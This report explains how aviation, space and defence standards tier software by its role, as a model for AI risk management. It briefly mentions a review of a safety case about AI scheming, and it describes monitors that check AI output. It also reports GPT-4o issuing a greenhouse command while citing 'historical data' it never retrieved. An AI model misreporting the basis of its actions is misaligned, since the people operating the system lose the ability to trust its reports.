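# Tiering AI components by their role in a system rather than by model capability

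## What does it mean to sort AI components by role?

Role-based tiering is a method from safety engineering for deciding how strictly developers must build and check one part of a larger system. Engineers assign the part to a tier based on what would happen to people or to the mission if it went wrong. Makers of aircraft and spacecraft already sort their software this way. AI companies mostly sort models by what they can do, and it is an open question whether role-based tiering could replace that approach, fully or partly.

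An airline could use the same large language model for two jobs. In the first, the model reads a mechanic's log entry and drafts a maintenance note, which an engineer checks before it goes into the record. In the second, it reads the aircraft's sensors and sends commands straight to the actuator that sets the angle of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The model would get the same score on any test of ability in either job, but a bad draft would usually take a few minutes of the engineer's time to fix, while a bad elevator command near the ground could kill everyone on board.

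Similar systems exist for both jobs. *LogSyn* (2025) describes a framework in which a language model turns the free-text maintenance logs of small aircraft into short structured summaries, using a public dataset of 6,169 records. The closest example of direct control has lower stakes. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), Rasheed, Ravik and San let OpenAI's GPT-4o run the heater and fan of an acrylic greenhouse about half a metre across. Given only a prompt with the target, inside and outside temperatures, the model tracked the target reasonably well. In one run with a database attached, the researchers asked for 31.0 °C when the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C and told the model to use an earlier experiment as a guide, but the query for the earlier temperatures failed. The model still issued a command, setting the heater to 75% and turning on the fan (the main means of cooling), and cited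 "historical data" that it had never retrieved.

### Failures, hazards and risks

What happened in the greenhouse was a failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, defines a failure as any occurrence that stops a component from working as intended, whether the component gives wrong output or none.

A hazard is a condition in the world from which harm can follow, such as an aircraft pitching nose-down without a command. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) insist that hazards all lie in a system's environment, so it makes no sense to discuss the safety of a mechanism on its own. This, they say, is why the FAA certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only in its role within a particular function of a particular airplane. *Unsafe at any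 AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, instead places hazards in the condition of the system itself, but both papers treat a hazard as something that exists before anyone gets hurt.

Software can also be hazardous when it does exactly what its specification requires. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI developers for assuming that a system is safe if it does what they intended. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor reading. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents to the stage at which engineers check the safety requirements against the hazards, because the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of that single sensor fault.

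Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, and applies it to AI. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of hardware failures from records of how often parts break. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes. Khlaaf argues that measuring these failures as if they were random is infeasible and distracts from finding the mistakes. The problem is worse for learned models, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. Software engineers therefore use severity to decide how much care a component needs, and when a hazard is severe, they develop the component more rigorously instead of measuring its failure rate.

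### From harm back to the component

A component is a bounded part of a system, such as a program or a trained model with its surrounding code. Its role consists of what the system relies on it to do, what authority it has, and what checks lie between its output and the outside world. By these definitions, the airline has one model but two components, and each gets its own tier.

A component's role depends largely on how much authority it has and what checks exist on it. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference talk on the US military's system-safety standard of that name, describes the standard's categories of software control. The top category covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nothing else has a chance to detect a fault and intervene. In lower categories, an independent mechanism has time to intervene, or a person has to complete the command. Near the bottom,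 the software only supplies information that an operator takes into account. Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the hazard to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs.

The elevator job belongs at the top of that scale, and the maintenance note belongs near the bottom, provided the engineer actually checks it. If a draft leaves out a crack and the engineer signs it without opening the original log entry, the engineer hasn't checked it and the tier is too low. NASA assigns its own software classes partly by how much people depend on a system.

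A failure condition is a state of the whole system that arises from one or more failures, and engineers describe it by its effect on people or the mission. The FAA's definition also includes the phase of flight, adverse operating conditions and outside events. For example, an aircraft's elevator moving without a command may be survivable at cruising altitude but fatal on final approach. A component's criticality level is set by the worst failure condition it can cause or contribute to. Civil aviation has five levels, from no safety effect to catastrophic.

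Designers can limit the effects of a component's failure through isolation and monitoring. Isolation keeps one component's failure from reaching another through memory, timing, data or power. If the note-drafting program shared a computer with the autopilot, isolation would keep a crash in the first from freezing the second. A monitor is a separate, usually simpler component that checks another's output and blocks or replaces it when it breaks a rule. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also use the word "guard", recommend one where a result is hard to produce but easier to check. The monitor can work without checking whether the answer is a good one. A cut-out that switched off the greenhouse heater at 40 °C would have let GPT-4o's arbitrary command through, since 75% is an ordinary setting, but would still have kept the plant from overheating.

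Role-based tiering starts from possible harm and works back to the component. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers first describe the environment and what the system must do in it, then look for ways the two together could hurt someone. From these they write safety requirements, for instance that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. A fix can introduce new hazards (a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail), so they repeat the analysis until it stops changing. They then write the detailed specification, build and check the components, and set out a written argument that the system is safe. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018), from the US standards agency NIST, follows a similar order for information systems, working down from an organisation's goals to its systems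 and only then to their components.

This order is awkward for a general-purpose model, which is built for use in many different systems. Its maker does not know the environment, so it cannot start the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application is responsible for the early steps. Khlaaf likewise wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The comparison is with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

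### From ability forward to safeguards

A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers stricter safeguards once a model has it or may have it. For example, a developer might test a model for skill at breaking into computer networks and, if it crosses the threshold, guard the model's files more closely or restrict who may use it. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the main companies track cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research, and legislation in the European Union and California increasingly requires frameworks of this sort.

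Tiering by capability doesn't require anyone to know the model's eventual job in advance, which is an advantage for a general-purpose model. But it has to use ability as a proxy for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible, and often neglect the outside circumstances that determine how likely and how severe it would be. The airline's two jobs would be placed in the same tier because they use the same model.

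### Why have tiers at all?

Components need sorting because holding all of them to the strictest standard would be too expensive. Aircraft software makers rely mainly on code review, testing and static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it), and Bloomfield and Rushby describe even these fairly elementary methods as slow and expensive. Paulsen and colleagues justify ranking components by criticality on the same grounds, since an organisation with finite resources cannot protect everything equally. Tiers let it concentrate effort on the components whose failure would do the most harm. NASA, for example, applies fewer and less rigorous requirements to its lower software classes.

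Critical reliability takes different methods as well as more money. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a team cannot get from everyday reliability to critical reliability by working harder with the same methods. Critical systems need failure rates on the order of one in a billion per hour, which are outside anyone's personal experience. The strongest methods for reaching them depend on engineers understanding how the software works, and engineers mostly cannot do that for a learned model. Putting the maintenance-note drafter in the top tier would probably mean having no drafter at all, with little benefit if an engineer reads every draft anyway.

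In established fields, a standard sets how much assurance work each level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found no such standard for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

### Three tests of a tiering method

Applying less scrutiny to lower tiers is safe only if components are in the right tiers. Any tiering method, whether by role or by capability, therefore has to produce tiers that people can assign consistently, that stay accurate over time, and that capture the risks that matter.

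Consistency means that two competent reviewers with the same facts should reach the same tier, so reviewers first need the facts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's written argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against its developers. The reviewers wanted to know whether the rigour of the argument matched the criticality of the hazard. The company had supplied no criticality analysis, so they made their own, using a car industry scheme that weighs how severe the harm is, how exposed people are to it and how well anyone can control it. Severity was easy to settle because the company had said it was concerned about severe harm. Exposure depended on what "internal deployment" meant, and could be high if the model worked across Google on products such as Search, Android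 and Chrome. Another reviewer who assumed a small research trial could reasonably have rated exposure lower.

Incentives make disagreement worse, since a lower tier is cheaper to comply with. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game a classification scheme's definitions to lighten their regulatory burden, and that general-purpose systems do not fit easily into any one category to begin with. Similarly, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, if one company adopts a weaker threshold, others will come under pressure to match it.

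A tier that was correct when assigned can also become wrong later. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. A component's tier holds only within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Smith advises engineers to reassess the control category of old software whenever they connect it to a larger system.

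With language models, the change can be very small. Rasheed and colleagues rewrote one sentence of their greenhouse controller's prompt to put limiting fan use ahead of reaching the target temperature. Fan use fell, and in the versions that used a predictive model, the temperature strayed further from the target whenever the target dropped. No code changed that would have prompted another review. Capability thresholds also become outdated, because a model may gain abilities after its assessment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for this, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often do not.

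Coverage is probably the hardest test for role-based tiering, because an analysis that starts from a list of hazards cannot address a hazard missing from the list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says it is unclear which hazardous events frontier AI developers should identify. Small harms can also be missed. Bloomfield and Rushby note that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. A note drafter given a low tier at one airline might deserve a higher one if every airline used it and it made the same omission everywhere. Role-based tiering also doesn't cover a model used outside its intended system. Someone who steals the airline's model and asks it for help with a weapon is using it in a role the airline's engineers never analysed.

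Capability thresholds exist largely for cases like the theft, and they miss some other risks. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that they suit risks that performance tests do not reveal, such as harm to fundamental rights. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the international commitments behind many company frameworks focus on malicious users of very powerful future systems, when faults in ordinary systems can hurt people too. GPT-4o's greenhouse command was such a fault, and a threshold for dangerous capabilities would not have flagged it.

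## How do avionics and space standards set a component's level?

Engineers in civil aviation, European spaceflight, NASA and the US military follow much the same steps to set a component's level. They list what a vehicle has to do, work out how each function could fail, rate how bad each failure would be, and trace it to particular components. They then assign each component a level, which determines how much work its developers have to do. The four schemes differ on what counts as severe and on whether a check on a component should change its level.

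### Listing functions and failures

Civil aviation starts with a functional hazard assessment, which the FAA expects early in a design. Engineers ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or went wrong. For pitch control, they would consider what happens if the elevator fails completely, moves without a command, or perhaps moves too slowly to follow the pilot. They also ask whether the crew would notice in time.

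When the FAA classifies failures of the aircraft's own functions, it disregards the technology inside. An elevator controller gets the same list of failure conditions whether it runs ordinary code or a neural network, which is a large part of the method's appeal for AI. It also doesn't matter whether regulations require the equipment. They require position lights, whose failure may never be worse than minor, but not an autopilot, whose failure can be catastrophic.

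The FAA sorts failure conditions into five severity classes, each with its own limit on how often a condition may occur, on average, per flight hour. The final column gives the matching development assurance level (DAL).

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
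| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote: about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote: about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload, some discomfort | Probable: about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |

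As few as two deaths count as "several deaths," and the FAA also counts a condition as catastrophic by default if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

Engineers usually trace these conditions to components in two directions. A fault tree starts with one failure condition and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with a single part and works up to the effect on the aircraft. The FAA warns that conditions that are minor or major separately can be hazardous or catastrophic together, so a component that serves several functions needs particular care. If one program supplied airspeed to both the autopilot and the pilot's display, a wrong value could send the aircraft off course and hide the problem from the pilot.

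The worst of these conditions then sets the component's level, unless the design contains its failures well enough to justify a lower one.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions goes back to the certification of Concorde. By the FAA's account, the British authority of the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a budget of one per ten million hours for all system-related catastrophes combined. Checking every hazard against a shared budget was onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

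10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The hundred was assumed for convenience. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft designed with it, alongside other methods, have been acceptably safe in service. It doesn't treat the limit as a target for accident rates. It can accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit, but a rate under the limit isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

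A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 333 years to accumulate a billion flight hours, so no test programme could show a rate that low before the aircraft entered service. The FAA therefore also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. An airliner whose elevator depended on one computer would break this rule even if the computer were highly reliable.

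### Levels set the work, not the failure rate

The hourly limits suit hardware failures, but not mistakes in software. The FAA accepts that developers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states. For complex systems it relies on development assurance, in which developers take planned, systematic steps to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The more severe the effects of a failure, the more rigorous these steps must be.

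A program has DAL A when its developers have completed the most demanding set of tasks. Nobody has measured it failing less than once in a billion hours, and whether the tasks make it that reliable is a separate question.

For software, the tasks come from DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA that the FAA recognises as an acceptable method. It consists of objectives, such as showing that the source code matches the requirements. Some objectives need independence, which means that someone other than the author has to do the checking. The usual counts are:

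| DAL | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Required test coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

The workload increases most from level D to level C. At level D, developers test the program against its high-level requirements, but nobody has to review the source code. Moving from B to A adds only two objectives, both about test coverage, but it raises the number of objectives that need an independent checker by twelve.

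Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a stall-protection program should push the nose down if the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and the flaps are up. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line at least once, and a single test with both conditions true might do that. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the program does not push the nose down. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

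Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would achieve decision coverage but miss the mistake, because the program behaves correctly in both. MC/DC would catch it, because it requires a test with a steep angle and the flaps down, when the faulty program would wrongly push the nose down. But MC/DC only tests the code against its requirements, so it would not have caught the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS function, where the requirements were inadequate.

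### European space: people, missions and property

European space projects use standards from ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations. ECSS's *Dependability* (2017) has four severity categories, which cover more than injuries:

- **Catastrophic:** death or permanently disabling injury, but also loss of the system, loss of launch-site facilities or severe environmental damage.
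- **Critical:** loss of the mission, temporarily disabling injury or major damage to property.
- **Major:** major degradation of the mission.
- **Minor or negligible:** any lesser effect.

Engineers first rate each function from I to IV by the worst consequence of its failure, and they must ignore any back-ups when doing so. They then give the software a category from A to D. A program that is the only means of performing a category I function gets an A, with B for category II, C for III and D for IV. A suitable back-up, monitor or operating procedure can lower the software's category by one step.

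ECSS is more explicit than the FAA about failure rates. It forbids engineers from using an estimated probability of software failure to set the category, on the grounds that they can only assess software qualitatively.

The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the functions. ECSS notes that an incomplete or overly broad breakdown can produce a stricter category than necessary. If a team listed "control the spacecraft" as one function, every program involved would be categorized by the worst thing that could happen to the spacecraft. This problem would probably arise often with a general-purpose model that handled many jobs through one interface.

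ECSS's *Software product assurance* (2025), the current revision of its software quality standard, specifies which requirements apply to each category. It applies the same requirements to categories A and B. For category C, it drops independent verification and validation, a requirement to repeat some tests on code without the instructions added for measurement, and one point about safety features in operation. For category D, it drops far more, including the software safety analysis and formal unit testing (testing small pieces of the program separately).

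Categories A and B differ in test coverage. In its companion standard on software engineering, ECSS (2025) requires 100% statement and decision coverage for both, but 100% MC/DC only for A. For the remaining combinations of category and coverage type, the developer and the customer agree on a figure. For category A, developers must also measure coverage of the machine code if they can't trace it back to the source code, because the compiler may have added branches that aren't in the source.

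European teams have had little practice with category A, probably because projects generally treat the loss of an uncrewed satellite as critical rather than catastrophic. *Methodology and Tooling to Promote Flight Software to ECSS Category A*, a presentation at a European Space Agency event, says these teams are "not used to" meeting the category's requirements or producing the evidence, and their quality-assurance staff are not used to interpreting it. The presentation also lists flaws in earlier attempts. For example, the developers of a safety unit on the ATV, a cargo ship that supplied the International Space Station, had measured a weaker form of coverage on the machine code and had not done MC/DC.

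### NASA: a class and a separate safety question

NASA's software requirements, NPR 7150.2, classify software mainly by the kind of system it belongs to. In revision D, Class A covers spacecraft that carry people, and Class B covers other spacecraft and large aeronautical vehicles. Class C includes mission support and major test facilities, Class D includes basic research and engineering tools, Class E covers early design concepts and exploratory work, and Class F covers business and general office computing. The classes also reflect how much the agency has invested in a project and how important the project is, so the software that flies a billion-dollar robotic probe is in Class B even if its failure could not hurt anyone.

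A class based on the type of project can be too low for a dangerous component in a modest project, so NASA separately assesses whether the software is safety-critical. Software is safety-critical if a hazard analysis shows, for example, that it can contribute to a hazard or that it controls or mitigates one. A program that relieves pressure in a laboratory test rig could be in a low class and still be safety-critical, because its failure might kill a technician.

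This second question can change the work considerably. For classes A to D, NASA's software handbook suggests the same coverage figures as the European ones, so projects in classes C and D can negotiate all of them. But NASA's *SWE-219*, added in revision D, requires 100% MC/DC for safety-critical software. Under this requirement, the program on the test rig would go from a negotiable target to the strictest one, and the agency's technical authorities would have to approve any shortfall.

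### US defence: rating how much control software has

The US military's scheme is the most explicit about role. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, gives a general method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. Engineers combine the severity of a mishap with its probability for hardware, but for software they replace probability with a rating of how much control the software has.

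The rating has five categories, from *autonomous* software, where nothing else can intervene, down to software with *no safety impact*. *Semi-autonomous* software either leaves an independent safety mechanism time to act or displays information that a person must respond to immediately to prevent an accident. *Redundant fault-tolerant* software needs something or someone else to complete its commands, and the system must also have independent protections against each hazard. *Influential* software only informs a person's decisions.

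Severity depends on financial loss as well as injuries. A mishap is catastrophic if it causes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Engineers look up the severity and the control category in a matrix to find the software criticality index, which runs from 1 (strictest) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
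| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 does not require the code analysis, and index 3 does not require the design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Software at index 5 needs no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that it has no safety role. If developers leave some of the required work undone, an official must formally accept the resulting risk, which is rated from high at index 1 to low at index 4.

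Under the matrix, autonomy isn't dangerous in itself. Autonomous software that could cause a marginal injury gets a 3, and so does software that only informs a decision in which a mistake could kill someone. The airline's maintenance-note drafter would be influential software, and it would get an index of 3 if an omitted crack could bring down an aircraft. That index requires a good deal of work for a program that only writes drafts. In civil aviation the drafter would have no DAL, because the FAA's rule covers equipment installed on the aircraft and the drafter runs on the ground.

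MIL-STD-882E has changed little since 2012. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023) lists Change 1, dated September 2023, as the active version. DeLuca, presenting the work of a US defence working group, linked that change to a plan for reducing harm to civilians. The group was also preparing to ask outside standards bodies whether they could write or adapt a standard for the defence department.

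Local offices can adapt the scheme. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one of its test complexes, keeps the five control categories but labels them A to E. It also treats the parent standard's "serious" risks as "high", so the same unfinished work can carry a higher risk rating there than elsewhere in the military.

### One function under four schemes

Suppose a program moves the elevator of a winged vehicle on its final approach to a runway. The table gives the likely results for three cases. In the first, people are on board and nothing can correct the program. In the second, the vehicle is worth $50 million and lands with nobody on board or nearby. In the third, people are on board and a pilot has to confirm each command.

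| Scheme | Crewed, no check | Uncrewed, no check | Crewed, pilot confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | DAL A | Unclear | DAL A, or lower if the pilot can reliably correct errors |
| ECSS | Category A | Category A or B | Category B, if the check is effective |
| NASA | Class A for a spacecraft, B for a large aircraft; safety-critical | Class B; safety-critical if the hazard analysis finds a hazard | Same as with no check |
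| MIL-STD-882E | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 2, if the system has the required protections |

The schemes mostly agree when people are on board and nothing can intervene. NASA would put a large research aircraft's software in Class B because of the type of vehicle, but the software would also be safety-critical, so it would need full MC/DC regardless of class.

The standards agree less when no one is aboard. The FAA wrote its severity classes for airliners, and they mostly describe harm to people, but its default rule would still make a failed landing catastrophic. ECSS classes loss of the system as catastrophic and loss of the mission as critical, and a crashed spaceplane arguably involves both losses. The worst consequence should determine the rating, but ECSS also leaves the customer and supplier to agree on what the criteria mean, so two projects could reasonably choose different categories.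 Under MIL-STD-882E, the vehicle's price determines the category.

Each scheme takes account of the pilot's confirmation at a different point. When engineers rate a failure's severity, the FAA lets them consider the crew's ability to notice and correct it. The European rules require the severity to stay the same but allow the software's category to fall. The US military changes the control rating instead. At NASA, the confirmation changes neither the software's class nor the finding that it is safety-critical.

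How much credit a human check gets therefore depends partly on the rulebook, and the evidence for that credit can be thin. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. The analysis may assume that the pilot responds correctly if the pilot can recognise the warning and the response doesn't take too much work. That may be reasonable for a trained pilot responding to a rare and obvious alarm. It is a much weaker assumption for someone who approves a language model's output hundreds of times a day, which is the kind of check many AI systems rely on.

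## When may a design lower a component's level?

A component can take a lower level than the worst effect of its failure implies if that effect also requires another part of the system to fail. The two failures must be independent enough that one rarely comes with the other.

An airliner landing in fog might use a complex guidance program that works out the descent path from several sensors. A wrong path could cause a catastrophic crash, so the designers add a monitor, a much smaller program that compares the aircraft's height and rate of descent with fixed limits and orders a climb if either is out of bounds. A wrong path then causes a crash only if the monitor misses it.

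### Sharing a level between components

Civil aviation's allocation rules come from ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. It uses functional failure sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that can cause a given failure condition. In the landing example, the wrong path and the missed warning form a two-member set.

Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, write the rule with numbers, counting level A as 4 and level E as 0. If a failure condition calls for level k, engineers have two options. They can give one member at least k and the others at least k − 2, or they can give two members at least k − 1 and any others at least k − 2. A member that can cause the condition alone gets the full k. In letters, the options are:

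| Failure condition | Single member | One member carries the full level | Two members share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, others at least C | Two at B, others at least C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, others at least D | Two at C, others at least D |
| Major | C | One at C, others by their own effects | Two at D, others by their own effects |

The landing system could therefore have guidance at level A and the monitor at C, both at B, or guidance at C and the monitor at A. The last option is usually the most attractive because the most demanding work falls on the small program. The guidance program would need tests that run every line of its code, and only the monitor would need full MC/DC. This option would also suit a learned model in the guidance role, although Europe's aviation regulator does not allow level reductions inside an AI component.

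*Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008) presented a draft of these rules to an FAA conference and described several limits on them. One is that a member's level may not be lower than its own failure would require with the other members working. If the guidance program fails and the monitor catches it, the crew has to abandon the landing, which might be a major condition and so allow level C. But close to the ground, there may be no room to climb away. A guidance failure there could cause a crash by itself, so the program would need level A even if the monitor worked.

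The developers must also integrate the whole function at level A, so two programs at B do not add up to an A by themselves. Engineers cannot apply the rule repeatedly to split an A into two Bs and then into four Cs, as certification specialists had worried a team might. Beland, who called this arithmetic "DALgebra", explained that every further split must stay in the table row of the original failure condition. A catastrophic function must therefore have at least one part at A or two at B, however many parts it has.

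Real aircraft have many overlapping failure sets, so a choice made for one set restricts the choices for others. Sorokos and colleagues give an example with made-up costs, in which developing a component costs 50 at level A, 40 at B and 20 at C. One of their four components can cause a failure condition alone, so it must be at A. Developing all four at A would cost 200, but the rules allow two at A and two at C, which would cost 140. Replacing one A and one C with two Bs would add 10.

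A real system may have hundreds of thousands of possible allocations, so researchers have automated the search. In *DALculus*, Bieber, Delmas and Seguin turned the ARP4754A rules into a formal theory and built a tool that checks or optimises an allocation. Sorokos and colleagues derive the failure sets from a model of the system and look for the cheapest permitted levels. A search like this will probably use every reduction the model allows, so if the model leaves out a shared cause of failure, some components are likely to get levels that are too low.

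The newer revision, ARP4754B, keeps the general principles. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the detailed steps for assigning levels have moved to a companion document, ARP4761A.

### Smaller reductions in space, larger ones in cars

European space standards allow a component's category to drop by only one step, and the design must include a "compensating provision". The handbook *Software dependability and safety* (ECSS, 2017) gives the example of a hardware thermostat that caps the temperature whatever the thermal software commands. A provision that is itself software keeps the full category of the function it protects.

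Under these rules, the landing monitor would be in category A and the guidance program in category B, one step higher than aviation's C. Putting the guidance program in B instead of A would save little, because the two categories differ mainly on MC/DC.

Engineers also have to show that the provision works in time. The handbook warns about teams that justify a lower category by saying they can patch the software in flight. If a failure puts a satellite into a safe mode that it can survive for seven days, the team must show that they could always find the cause, correct the program, verify the correction and upload it within that time.

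Carmakers have more freedom than aircraft designers to lower a component's level. Their standard, ISO 26262, has levels from A (lowest) to D (strictest). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains that designers can build a level D function from two level B components, or a level C function from an A and a B, if the components are properly independent. Both components of the level D function are then two levels below it, while two aviation components that share a level can each be only one level below their function.

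*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* (da Silva Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, 2014) reports that making these splits by hand is difficult and produces varying results. Two competent teams could therefore agree on how dangerous a car's function is and still give its components different levels.

### Independence in function and in design

ARP4754A calls for two kinds of independence. Components have functional independence if they have different functions and requirements, which protects against mistakes in writing or interpreting a shared requirement. They have design independence if their designs differ, which protects against shared coding errors and problems caused by a shared programming language or tool.

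Independent designs don't guarantee independent requirements, or the reverse. Suppose two teams write the guidance program and the monitor in different languages, but both work from a document that gives the wrong elevation for the runway. Both programs will be wrong even though their designs are independent. Or suppose the requirements are separate and correct, but both programs use the same mathematics library. One bug in the library could then corrupt both the path and the check on it.

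Under the draft rules Beland described, engineers can lower levels only where they can show the relevant independence. Without design independence, any shared item takes the level of the worst failure condition, so the mathematics library would be at level A. Without functional independence, the functions themselves stay at level A, although separately designed programs can still share the level between them.

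Physical redundancy doesn't count towards a lower level. Two copies of the guidance program on two computers would protect the aircraft from a broken computer, but both copies would contain the same mistakes.

### Keeping failures apart

Separately designed programs can still interfere with each other while they run, for example if one overwrites the other's data in memory. If engineers cannot prevent such interference, ECSS requires both programs to take the higher category.

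Older airliners largely avoided the problem by giving each function its own computer. Newer designs save weight, power and money by running several functions on shared machines. Rushby (1999) argues in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that for a shared computer to be as safe as separate ones, the software in each partition, or protected section of the computer, must behave and perform the same way whatever the software in the other partitions does.

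Designers usually protect memory with a memory management unit, hardware that checks every address a program tries to use. The kernel, a small core of the operating system, gives each partition its own set of permitted addresses, and the hardware blocks access to all others. The kernel can also divide processor time by giving each partition a fixed period. If the program that draws the cabin map gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own period, and the autopilot still runs on schedule.

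ARINC 653 standardises the interface between avionics programs and a partitioned operating system. Rapita Systems, which sells avionics testing tools, quotes the standard's warning that compliance does not assure robust partitioning, so developers have to prove that separately. Rushby argues that the partitioning mechanism must be at least as critical as the most critical function it supports.

Designers can also let data flow in only one direction. The landing monitor needs to read the guidance program's output, but the guidance program doesn't need to write to the monitor. Rushby considers partitions that protect a main function from lesser ones but don't protect the lesser ones from it. He doubts they would make much difference to cost, since many systems need protection in both directions.

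Partitions cannot stop every failure from spreading. They do not protect against a broken processor, so the landing monitor needs its own hardware. They also do not stop a wrong number from arriving through a permitted channel, so the receiving program has to check its inputs.

ECSS describes a case in which a low-category program sends a burst of data over a shared network and makes a critical program miss a deadline. The low-category program has met all its requirements, so developing it more rigorously would not help. Engineers have to limit its use of the network or protect the critical program.

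### Using a simple program to control a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex design, a general version of the landing arrangement. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and switching logic that selects which one controls the system.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting problem. A team has a slow sorting program that it has proved correct and a fast one that it cannot verify. It lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A verified checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program is badly written or is replaced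 by a person sorting by hand.

Control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. The switching logic instead checks whether the system would still be stable after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine. If the command might lead to instability, the logic rejects it. Otherwise, it accepts the complex controller's command without confirming that it is the right one.

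Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should fly within the limits the secondary controller can handle. Sha also describes a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify above level C but sends commands to a level A autopilot.

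Such an arrangement is safe only if engineers can verify that isolation prevents faults in the complex program from corrupting the simple controller or the switching logic. They must also verify that the simple controller will run in time and work correctly despite the faults the designers have planned for. In the landing example, the monitor has to act while the aircraft is still high enough to climb away.

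The standards body ASTM applies the same idea to aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents run-time assurance, or checking a function while it operates, as an alternative to assuring it during design. When a monitor detects that the complex function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, it disengages that function and starts a recovery function. The run-time assurance components must meet whatever level the safety assessment sets. One of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

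The method works only for dangers that engineers can express as a limit. The landing monitor would catch a steep descent but not a smooth approach to a taxiway. The airline's maintenance-note drafter is a worse candidate, because no simple rule can detect that a note has left out a crack.

### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

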